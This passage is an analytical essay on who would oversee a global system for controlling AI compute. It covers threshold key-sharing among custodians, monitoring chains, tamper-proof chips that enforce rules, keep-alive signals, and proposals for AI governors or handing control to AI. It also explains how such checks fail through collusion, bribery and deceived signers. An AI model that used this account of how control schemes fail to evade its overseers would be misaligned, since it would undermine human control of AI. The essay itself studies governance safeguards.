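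The risk of falling into dictatorship matters less if people can get out again. If a free government has an annual chance *f* of falling into dictatorship, and a dictatorship has an annual chance *r* of ending, the long-run share of time spent under dictatorship is *f*/(*f* + *r*). With *f* at 1 percent and *r* at 3 percent, that share is 25 percent. If losing rival states and places of refuge cut *r* to 0.1 percent, it would rise to about 91 percent. Separate countries also tend to have their bad periods at different times, so people can escape from one to another, whereas a single government's bad periods would affect everyone at once.

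Somin argues against world government, but an enforcement system could be much smaller. If it controlled only large clusters of AI chips, dissidents could still flee abroad and countries could still compete over taxes and laws. Developers of forbidden AI would have nowhere to go, but that is the purpose of enforcement. Other people could lose their refuge if the system could track people or controlled something every country needed. For example, custodians able to switch off a country's data centres could press its government to hand over an exile. Somin warns that strong global institutions can become a world government in all but name, and that voters may be less alert to one that isn't called a world government.

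Outside checks on governments do not always work even now. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years, despite hostile rivals and a much richer neighbour. Rivalry between states can also do harm. It took a world war to remove Hitler, and competition is one reason states build dangerous technologies. A global system would remove a safeguard that is real but slow, unreliable and sometimes very destructive.

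### Succession and the 5 percent estimate

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that rivals can also weaken a dictatorship by influencing its future leaders. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. In extracts published on Econlib in 2005, Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime needs committed successors to last, but as long as freer countries exist, it must expose those successors to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the great technological danger. Somin, who builds on Caplan's work, mentions longer lives for rulers and better ways of screening successors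 for loyalty.

In a passage he later quoted on Econlib, Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. *The totalitarian threat* describes totalitarian regimes as ones that try to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology, a ruling party and police terror. The estimate does not cover a council that used its powers to enrich its members' companies, or a totalitarian world government that fell after 900 years.

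The estimate is also unconditional. It allows for the possibility that nobody ever creates a world government, so it is not the chance that a particular enforcement system would become totalitarian. Suppose that a world government has a one-in-four chance of emerging and that global totalitarianism could arise in no other way. An overall risk of 5 percent would then mean a 20 percent risk once a world government existed. A narrow system might carry a much lower risk, but Caplan's figure provides no basis for estimating how much lower.

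Caplan admits the number involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of lasting totalitarianism over roughly the next century at less than 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The two figures are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 percent per century. But their definitions differ, and neither estimate rests on data about world governments, since there has never been one.

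Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats. This comparison depends on how likely the other catastrophes are. Of those covered in the 2008 book that includes his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause, and he thought AI might be no greater a threat to a reader's life than air travel. Someone who thinks AI or engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than he did could accept his account of succession and still reject his conclusion.

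### Decay, and competence with bad values

A global system could go badly wrong without a tyrant. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that large software systems decay as programmers add features. Once-separate parts come to depend on one another, so each change takes more work, until the owners replace the whole system. Laws also become more tangled, older companies grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. A better competitor can replace a decaying company, but a global authority would have no competitors. In an enforcement system, the list of banned activities might grow after every scare and rarely shrink, because no official would want to be responsible for removing an item.

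The evidence that a global system would decay is mostly analogy, and some of the analogies suggest it might not. Hanson notes that a company's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, and that life on Earth as a whole keeps accumulating innovations. He leaves open which of these systems global governance resembles, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. If so, a narrow system would be safer than a broad one.

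Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* warns of a danger he had missed, a competent world government with bad values. He thinks a world government of any existing kind would probably not last long, because such governments become less competent as they grow. A competent one might use futarchy, Hanson's own proposal for choosing policies by betting markets that predict which ones will best achieve agreed goals. If its goal were to survive as long as possible while keeping residents content, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, even as humanity drifted towards extinction. Better staff and methods would make such a system more dangerous. Kant had a milder worry, that humanity's "vitality" might fall asleep once a union of states kept the peace, but he still favoured the union.

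### Whether distrust makes custodians worse

The economist Bruno Frey, in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), argues that Hume's advice to write rules as if everyone were a potential cheat can backfire, because such rules may destroy the goodwill that kept many people honest. Frey, Stutzer and Benz, in *Trusting Constitutions* (2001), explain this "crowding out". When people feel controlled by an outside rule, they stop relying on their own reasons for doing the right thing. They may also resent a rule that gives no credit to their good motives. Rules that people see as supportive, or that they helped to make, can have the opposite effect.

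The evidence comes from tax records in Switzerland's cantons for 1965, 1970 and 1978. In cantons where citizens had the most direct say through public meetings, referendums and initiatives, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons. In those that relied most on elected representatives, the share was four points above average. These figures are adjusted for tax rates, income, audits and fines. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically significant effect, which fits the idea that taxpayers' honesty did not depend mainly on fear of punishment.

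The result may not apply to custodians. Strong public spirit may have led cantons to adopt direct democracy, rather than resulting from it. Taxpayers who hide income also do far less harm than an official who misuses a global shutdown power. Frey himself thinks a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation. His main remedy, letting people take part in decisions, would be hard to use in an inspectorate that had to keep its methods secret.

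Brennan and Buchanan make the opposite prediction. They think public spirit is fragile, and that it may flourish best where social order does not depend on it. An honest inspector might welcome a rule that two people must sign every shutdown order, because it gives a good reason to refuse a superior who wants one signed quickly. The same inspector might resent a camera over the desk. Bostrom's proposal to monitor everything the Panopticon's officers do is closer to the camera. If Frey is right, such monitoring could make the people with the most opportunity to abuse the system less honest. This would strengthen the case for refusal, because trusting the custodians and watching them closely would both be risky.

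### What the "no angels" premise establishes

The argument may prove too much. Police officers also have careers and fears, and whoever appoints them also has to be trusted. If that were enough reason to reject a global enforcement system, it would be enough to reject every police force and state. A consistent anarchist might accept this, but most people who distrust a global system do not want to abolish their local police.

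Madison held the same view of human nature, but he saw it as a reason to have a government as well as a reason to restrain one. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Because people are not angels, he argued, a government must be able to control the governed and must also be made to control itself. He thought elections were the main way to control a government, with rival branches as an extra precaution.

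The premise does rule out any plan whose safety depends on finding exceptionally good people. Designers should assume that the system will at some point have a bad custodian, and should explain how other people would notice and what those people could do about it. A proposal that leaves this to unnamed overseers, as Bostrom's Panopticon does, is incomplete.

But the premise does not show how often custodians would abuse their power, how bad the abuse would be, or whether anyone could reverse it. All three depend on how the enforcement body is designed. A body that can only count chips gives a knave fewer opportunities for abuse than one that can watch everyone's home. A global body is harder to escape than a national one, but how much this matters depends on the body's powers.

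Brennan and Buchanan insist on using the same model of human behaviour for every institution, so someone who assumes that custodians are knaves must assume the same of people outside the system, such as company directors, generals and laboratory workers. Refusing to build the system leaves those people with whatever dangerous power they already have. Somin thinks agreements between major powers can deal with most global problems, and cites the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, but he accepts that a world government might turn out to be the only solution to some grave danger. In such a case, opponents of the system would have to show that its custodians were likely to do more harm than the danger.

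## The proposal to divide the key among custodians who check one another

Madison expected officials to be ambitious, so he proposed using their ambition to make them check one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in *The Federalist 51*. Each branch of government should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have a personal motive to use those means, because their own standing depends on the powers of their office. A senator who wants influence, for example, will defend the Senate's powers. Rival interests thus make up for what Madison called "the defect of better motives".

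Designers of a global enforcement system can divide the key by giving watching, deciding and acting to separate bodies, or by requiring several custodians to agree before anyone uses a particular power. Either way, Madison's test is whether each custodian has both the means and a motive to resist the others. Inspectors might have the right to publish findings that a council has ignored, for example, but few would use it if the council controlled their promotions.

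Checks of this kind developed inside constitutional states. In *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet propose applying the separation of powers and federalism to AI, but acknowledge that these mechanisms depend on a structure of government able to distribute power. They leave authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry. A global system could not set those systems aside, because some of its custodians would come from states where officials who defied the leadership would soon lose their posts.

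### A circle of guards

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for work on designing rules for self-interested people, took up Juvenal's question in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He contrasted Juvenal with Plato, whose character Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz noted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", which is a problem if Glaucon is wrong and every guard needs another.

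Hurwicz also explained why well-designed rules are not enough. Rules list the moves people may make and the outcome of each combination of moves. Economists can often write them so that nobody gains by switching alone to a different permitted move, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Hurwicz disagreed with some economists who call such rules self-enforcing, because people can also make moves that the rules forbid, such as taking a bribe. He distinguished the game the designers intend from the "true game", which includes these illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds when people in the true game prefer keeping the rules to breaking them. A rule that five of seven custodians must approve a shutdown does not by itself stop anyone from bribing five custodians.

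Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could still end with people who are honest and have enough power or prestige to discourage corruption below them. He called these people "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. Voters can also end the chain. If the officials who enforce a law are corrupt and so are their supervisors, citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a reason to keep order. The voters are then the top guardians, although the officials at the bottom also guard the voters.

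Even selfish officials sometimes break a chain of corruption. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption, so self-interest was reason enough to run it. This is close to what Madison had in mind, but it depended on someone outside the scheme who stood to gain more by exposing it than by joining it.

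The most compact design in Hurwicz's lecture is a circle of three guards. The first protects the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third, so nobody goes unwatched. Hurwicz added the condition that watching must make people honest. This assumes much of what the circle is supposed to achieve, since three guards who watch one another can also agree to split the treasure.

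Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied what happens when guards can make such deals. He assumed that guards have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can bargain away a punishment that would leave the pair worse off. If a fine would cost one guard 1,000 and reporting the offence would earn the next guard only 100, both do better if the first pays the second 500 to stay silent. Strulovici found that monitoring is impossible under these assumptions unless rewards or punishments are unlimited, so the answer to Juvenal's question is "no one". The model leaves out Hurwicz's intervenors, who refuse such deals. A chain with a few of them could still work, so dividing the key reduces the need for good character but does not remove it.

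### Paying a monitor to look

Laziness can defeat a system of checks as easily as bribery can. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; journal version 2012) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has checked. If Ann pays him for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that all is well, he will make that report without looking. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count the money.

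In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

The same idea could apply to an inspector who checks data centers for forbidden AI training. Suppose a proper inspection takes time and trouble that the inspector values at 10, and the director of the inspectorate secretly orders a violation at one site in 20. The inspector receives a bonus *B* for finding a planted violation. A proper inspection earns an average bonus of *B*/20, so the inspector gains from doing one only if *B* is greater than 200.

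A bonus alone would let inspectors cheat in a new way, by reporting a violation at every site without looking. An inspector who did this would also collect *B*/20 on average and would save the 10. The director therefore needs a penalty *F* for false alarms. The cheating inspector would be wrong 19 times in 20, so the average penalty would be 19*F*/20. This has to exceed the 10 saved, so *F* must be greater than about 10.5.

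Rahman's own example uses rewards for both kinds of correct report and no fines. With the same figures, the reward would have to be more than about 10.5 for a correct all-clear and more than 200 for a correct alarm. This costs the director at least 20 per inspection on average, compared with 10 for the bonus and penalty, but it works where nobody can fine an inspector.

Organizations already use staged tests to check on inspectors, guards and police. Rahman notes that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport X-ray screens to see whether its inspectors notice, and that government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the guards. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see if the officers would hand them in. A global inspectorate could test its own inspectors by planting unlicensed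 chips in a warehouse.

The bonus must be larger when tests are rarer. With one planted violation in every 1,000 inspections, it would have to exceed 10,000. The bonus also covers only the inspector's effort. A company that was really breaking the rules might offer far more than 200 for a favourable report, so the director would also have to plant fake bribes. The New York and Oakland police similarly set up sham gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money.

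Genuine violations are also a problem, because if a waiter robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting it truthfully. This does little harm in Rahman's model, where the scheme deters the other workers from misbehaving, but a global inspectorate would exist to find real offenders. It would have to investigate every unplanned alarm before penalizing anyone, by sending someone else whose diligence is also in doubt.

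Above all, the scheme needs an honest principal, because Ann has to keep her tests secret, run them as often as she promised and pay what she owes. A dishonest director could warn favoured inspectors of coming tests, or test only the ones he wanted to dismiss. He could also run a forbidden project himself and, if an inspector found it, claim it was a test.

Rahman partly answers this with a version of his scheme in which payments between the monitor and the workers add up to zero. The principal then spends nothing and gains nothing by lying, so no one has to monitor the principal. But the director of a global system would have a political stake in the results even if no money were involved. Rahman also admits that his contracts don't prevent collusion, because the worker who receives the secret order can sell it to the monitor. If no single person can be trusted to run the tests, several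 people would have to authorize each test.

### How a threshold scheme works

A threshold scheme lets any *k* of *n* custodians act together and prevents any smaller group from acting. A committee that needs five votes out of seven is a simple example, but it depends on someone counting the votes and obeying the result. Cryptographers can instead build the rule into the key, so that it can't be used unless at least *k* custodians take part.

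The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for splitting a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16, and each custodian receives one of these points as a share. The first two custodians can see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. A custodian with only one point learns nothing, because a line through that point could start at any height. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a scheme that requires five custodians uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that four of the five required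 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

If the custodians combine their shares on one computer, whoever controls that computer briefly holds the whole key. Newer methods avoid this by letting each custodian produce part of a digital signature, so that nobody assembles the key.

The choice of *k* decides which failure is more likely. Take seven custodians, five of whom must agree, and suppose that each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The probability that at least five are corrupt is

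21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.018 percent. Here 21 is the number of ways to choose five custodians from seven, and 7 the number of ways to choose six. Now suppose instead that each custodian has a 10 percent chance of being absent or unwilling when the system has to act. Three missing custodians are enough to block action, and the probability of losing three or more is about 2.6 percent. The same calculation for other schemes gives these results:

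| Custodians needed | Chance that abuse is possible | Chance that action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

With a fixed number of custodians, raising the threshold makes abuse harder and paralysis more likely. Adding custodians can reduce both risks. The risk in each column is more than 30 times lower with a 4-of-7 scheme than with a single custodian, even though the scheme's members are no more honest or reliable. This is the strongest argument for relying on how the scheme is designed rather than on the character of its custodians.

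### Custodians who fail together

Those figures hold only if each custodian is corrupted independently. If there is also a 2 percent chance that one outside party, perhaps a state, gains control of all seven by bribing some and threatening the rest, the risk of abuse in the 5-of-7 scheme rises from 0.018 percent to about 2.02 percent. Recruiting more custodians does not help much. With 21 custodians and a threshold of 15, the chance of 15 independent corruptions is about three in 100 billion, but the total risk is still about 2 percent if the chance of one party controlling them all is unchanged.

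Custodians can also fail together without any of them being corrupt. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people had to approve the transfer, and they did so because the thieves had made the software they all relied on show what looked like a routine transaction. Custodians of a global system would be similarly vulnerable if they all judged a suspected violation from one inspectorate's report or one company's dashboard. To be independent, they would need separate sources of evidence and separate equipment, as well as separate employers.

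Choosing rivals as custodians helps protect against a common patron, since countries such as the United States and China are unlikely to take orders from the same person. But rivals also have friends to protect, so several may refuse to act together, just as several may be corrupted together. Suppose that in one case out of ten, the violator is an ally of three of the seven custodians, and those three always refuse to act against it. A 5-of-7 scheme would then fail to act in about 12 percent of cases instead of 2.6 percent. Lowering the threshold to four would let the other custodians act without those three, but it would also let any bloc of four act against the rest. The UN Security Council is an extreme case of this trade-off, because a single permanent member's veto can block action.

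### Lost keys and a jammed safe

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members are experts on this subject, set too high a threshold for its 2025 online election of three directors and four officers. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the votes, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the result. After a month of voting, one trustee, Moti Yung, was found to have permanently lost his part. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result.

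The association reran the election with a 2-of-3 threshold and, as heise online's *WTF* reported, a defined procedure for handling the keys. Any two trustees could now collude, which the original design was meant to prevent. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested five trustees and a threshold of three, which would have tolerated two lost keys and still prevented any two people from cheating. Under the assumptions in the table above, that scheme is less vulnerable than 2-of-3 to both lost keys and collusion. The failed election delayed the association by a few weeks, but in Petrie's chip design, where nobody can replace a lost signing key, the equivalent mistake would permanently disable the chips.

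The internet's address system has used a more forgiving arrangement since 2010. When a computer looks up a web address, digital signatures known as DNSSEC let it check that the answer is genuine, and all of these signatures depend on one root key. The non-profit ICANN keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant machines at two sites, in Virginia and California. Its staff use the key at ceremonies, normally held four times a year. Each site has its own seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three of them must attend each ceremony there. The volunteers cannot act without the staff either, because the staff control the building and the safes. Seven other volunteers hold shares that protect a backup of the key, and restoring it takes five of them.

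A ceremony needs only three of the seven volunteers, so absences are unlikely to block it. But in February 2020, ICANN had to postpone one for several days because the lock on a safe had failed. Everyone depended on the same safe, much as all the Bybit signers depended on the same display.

The ceremonies have a good record, but the volunteers have an easier task than global enforcers would. The volunteers meet on a schedule to follow a published script, and almost everyone who uses the internet wants them to succeed. They never have to decide whether a government is lying, and no powerful state loses a weapon or an industry when they sign.

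### Shared keys for AI chips

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a threshold scheme for AI. In *d/acc* (2025), he objects to Bostrom's freedom tags partly because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He prefers to make people legally liable for the harm AI does. But if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to prepare.

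Under his proposal, every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let the chip run only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. This is a keep-alive signal with a 3-of-3 threshold, so any one body could halt all the chips by refusing to sign.

Each of Petrie's licences works for one circuit on one chip, so the licensor can choose whose machines to stop. Buterin's signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies would have no practical way to authorize one chip without authorizing all of them. They could not punish a critic, favour a company or exempt an army. Buterin cares most about ruling out military exemptions, because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt their own from any ordinary safety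 law. He also argues that the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

The all-or-nothing rule prevents selective abuse because any halt stops every system. A body that stopped signing would shut down hospitals' AI systems along with dangerous research, so it might hesitate too long. A less scrupulous body could threaten a worldwide halt to extract concessions. Because restarting takes all three signatures, a single body could also prolong a halt after the other two thought the danger had passed.

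Accidents could also cause a worldwide halt. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of 100, because of a cyberattack, a strike or a budget dispute, the chance of at least one unintended halt in a year would be about 79 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce it to about 1.5 percent, but one worried body could no longer start a pause by itself. Longer-lasting signatures would also help, but they would delay a shutdown, as Petrie's multi-day licences would.

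Governments could hold the shares, and a licence could require approval from, say, five of seven. The two-member Council in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues works like a 2-of-2 scheme. Under a 5-of-7 rule, Washington and Beijing would need three more governments to authorize anything. But if chips needed regular licences to keep running, any three governments could switch off a country's chips by withholding approval. The members would want a low threshold for renewing licences if they mainly feared a hostile bloc switching off their chips, and a high one if they mainly feared uncontrolled AI.

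A government's share also passes to whoever wins the next election or coup. Seven governments that were independent when they signed the agreement might no longer be independent 20 years later, and the founders would have no say in who held the shares by then.

Neither version could start soon, because the necessary chips do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and that these chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Buterin calls his pause button a temporary stopgap, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. On these estimates, some of what the scheme was meant to restrain could move to unregulated machines before the scheme covered most of the world's chips.

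### Giving the public a share

Hurwicz's chain of guards ends with voters, but there is no world electorate. As a substitute, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, called for a global citizens' assembly on AI, alongside local ones, in Fortune (2023). In August 2026 she set out a faster plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

The plan has three stages, so that some text exists even if time runs out before the last one is finished. AI companies would first use their chatbots, some of which reach around a billion people a month, to ask the public what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online, and AI systems would facilitate. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums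 where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Parts of this proposal have precedents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than the company's standard model. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. These exercises show that large deliberations are possible, but the companies that organized them remained free to ignore the results.

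Landemore would give the assembly influence over the power to decide, by having it define what AI must not do, but no power to watch or to act. Its constitution would not bind anyone as a treaty does. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke although no court can enforce it. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips. The assembly would have no shutdown switch for anyone to seize, but it also could not stop a custodian who ignored it.

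The first stage has its own custodian problem, since the companies that the constitution is meant to guide would ask the questions and own the software that summarized the answers. Landemore acknowledges this, citing a comparison of 25 leading AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to understate the world's moral diversity. She suggests that using several companies' models would leave a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control them all. She therefore wants people to check the machines' reasoning at the later stages and the United Nations to convene the final assembly, which would give governments back some control over the agenda.

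## The proposal to replace human guardians with machines

Dividing a key among custodians still depends on some of them turning down a profitable deal. A machine guardian, meaning an AI system or fixed program that takes over monitoring, judging or enforcing from people, might remove that need because it has no use for a bribe and no relatives to threaten.

### What a machine could do better

Many weaknesses of human custodians come from their private interests, such as hopes of promotion or a second term. A program has no career to protect, so if its rule limits every training run to 10²⁴ operations, it will stop an ally's run at that point just as it would stop a rival's.

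People can also test a program for bias more thoroughly than they can test a judge. They can run the same case twice, changing only the name of the country, and see whether the verdict changes. A judge would remember the first hearing and might guess the purpose of the second. Once a program has passed thousands of such tests, engineers can copy it to every inspection site, whereas each additional human inspector has to be selected, trained and watched. But every copy would have any flaw that the tests missed.

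Privacy may be the greatest advantage of using machines. Human inspectors cannot forget the trade secrets or military plans they see, so states have good reason to keep inspectors out. A program could read a data centre's records, report only whether the site had broken a rule, and delete everything else. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay in favour of using AI to improve government, suggests that AI could help write and oversee secure software of this kind. It mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. It also mentions formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification is fair.

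### Three degrees of machine guardianship

Proposals differ in how much they leave to people:

| Degree | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Picks out suspicious cases | Judge each case and act on it |
| Self-executing rule | Checks a fixed condition and blocks whatever breaks it | Write the rule and update it |
| Governing AI | Interprets a broad goal, judges cases and acts | Set the goal, build the system and perhaps keep the power to correct it |

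In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, AI programs decide which feeds a human officer sees. This filter can prevent some abuses, because officers who cannot open a feed until a program flags it cannot look up a former spouse or a political opponent. The protection disappears if supervisors can override the filter, and they would probably want that power for emergencies.

Filters also leave officers with much discretion, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass destruction, and a filter flags 99 percent of these people and only one innocent person in 1,000. In a population of 8 billion, it would flag about 8,000 plotters and 8 million innocent people. Officers would have to decide which of them to investigate, so a dishonest officer could pursue an enemy, or ignore a friend and blame the workload.

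### Rules that the chips enforce

Self-executing rules would remove this discretion. The most developed proposal for AI comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Its lead author also designed the embedded off-switch. The newer system could check what a chip is computing as well as whether it has a licence:

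1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called a guarantee processor.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore measure, for example, how many operations a training run has used.
3. The processor signs its findings with a private cryptographic key. Processors on many chips can combine their findings into one statement, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.
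4. If the chip carries a set of rules, the processor blocks work that breaks them. The rules might require a licence for large training runs, halt training when a model passes a capability limit, or encrypt the finished model so that only approved chips can run it.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the private key and other secrets. It can also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.
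6. At regular intervals, perhaps every three months, the processor has to install an update to its built-in software. Otherwise it stops the chip from operating.

Petrie and colleagues compare the guarantee processor to a trusted third party. Two rival states might agree to limit their AI projects if each could be sure the other was complying, but neither wants the other's inspectors to see its work. An independent inspector could examine both projects and report only whether they complied. No existing body has enough trust from all the major powers to do this, so the processor would do it instead. Anyone could examine its design, and both states would monitor its manufacture.

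However, whoever signs the processor's updates could change its rules, even though the processor itself could not. Petrie and colleagues consider several arrangements for who would hold this power, ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. In their international version, each change would need signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of members. The signers would hold the key to the system under a threshold scheme, much as members of a council would.

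The regular update would also work as a keep-alive signal. If every key state had to sign each update, any of them could stop all the chips within three months by refusing. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring fewer signers to renew the existing rules than to change them. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor so that the signers could not destroy the chips remotely.

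Petrie and colleagues concede that a comprehensive global system would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no state could use the rules for its own political ends. They also describe a milder version in which the chips only verify claims and never block anything. That version would give governments no new power to coerce, but those governments would have to punish violations themselves.

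Even the stricter version could not bind every state permanently, because a country that makes its own chips could start producing ones without the device. A simple model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that countries would stay in the agreement if a state that broke it had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race for AI, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning were less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. As a rough calculation, if the agreement is worth 1 to a state and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, breaking the agreement at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the state would gain almost nothing by leaving.

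People would still need to monitor chip factories, keep a register of powerful chips and search for data centres that used other hardware. They would also have to judge intentions. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot detect whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system means to repair them or exploit them.

### Machines that would govern

A governing AI could, in principle, make these judgements too. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued for one in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019) because human enforcement seemed likely to fail. Torres observes that new technologies are giving small groups an unprecedented ability to attack. Some scholars had proposed mass surveillance in response, but Torres thinks the same technologies also weaken states' ability to enforce the law. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton"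 run by a friendly superintelligence. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Torres would base this one on a new social contract, under which people would presumably accept the machine's authority in return for protection.

Torres argues by elimination, so the conclusion fails if any other solution is good enough. The argument also assumes that someone can build a reliably friendly superintelligence. Torres treats this as an unsolved problem and offers the argument as a new reason to prioritize research on it.

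The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something more modest in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or control events. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans. It would control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

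Goertzel would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than return it to people. These restraints resemble constitutional limits on a president, but no court would enforce them, and the Nanny itself would estimate what the majority would oppose.

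Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to avoid having programmers choose the machine's values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. For example, someone might ask for box A because they believe it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. A helpful AI that understood this would give them box B. Yudkowsky's AI would apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, and act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

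One purpose of the plan was to stop people fighting for control of the AI. If programmers gave it their own moral views, everyone who disagreed would have a reason to seize the project or finish a rival one first. An AI that drew on everyone's wishes equally should produce the same outcome whoever built it, so nobody would gain much by taking over the project.

This works only if outsiders believe that the builders are running the program they announced. A group might also fight if it expected that people would abandon its beliefs if they knew more, and religious and political movements often disagree about what greater knowledge would show. The builders would still have to decide whose wishes to include, how to extrapolate them and how much agreement to require. Yudkowsky considered adding a "last judge", who would look at the predicted result and could only approve or veto it, but then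 someone would have to choose the judge. He later wrote that the plan was too complicated for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI.

### The dispute over handover in 2026

In November 2026, these ideas became the subject of a public dispute under the name "handoverism". *AI: "Handoverism". Who Decides?*, by the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), defines it as the view that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. Some people believe this will happen but not that it should. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He still preferred AI rule to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

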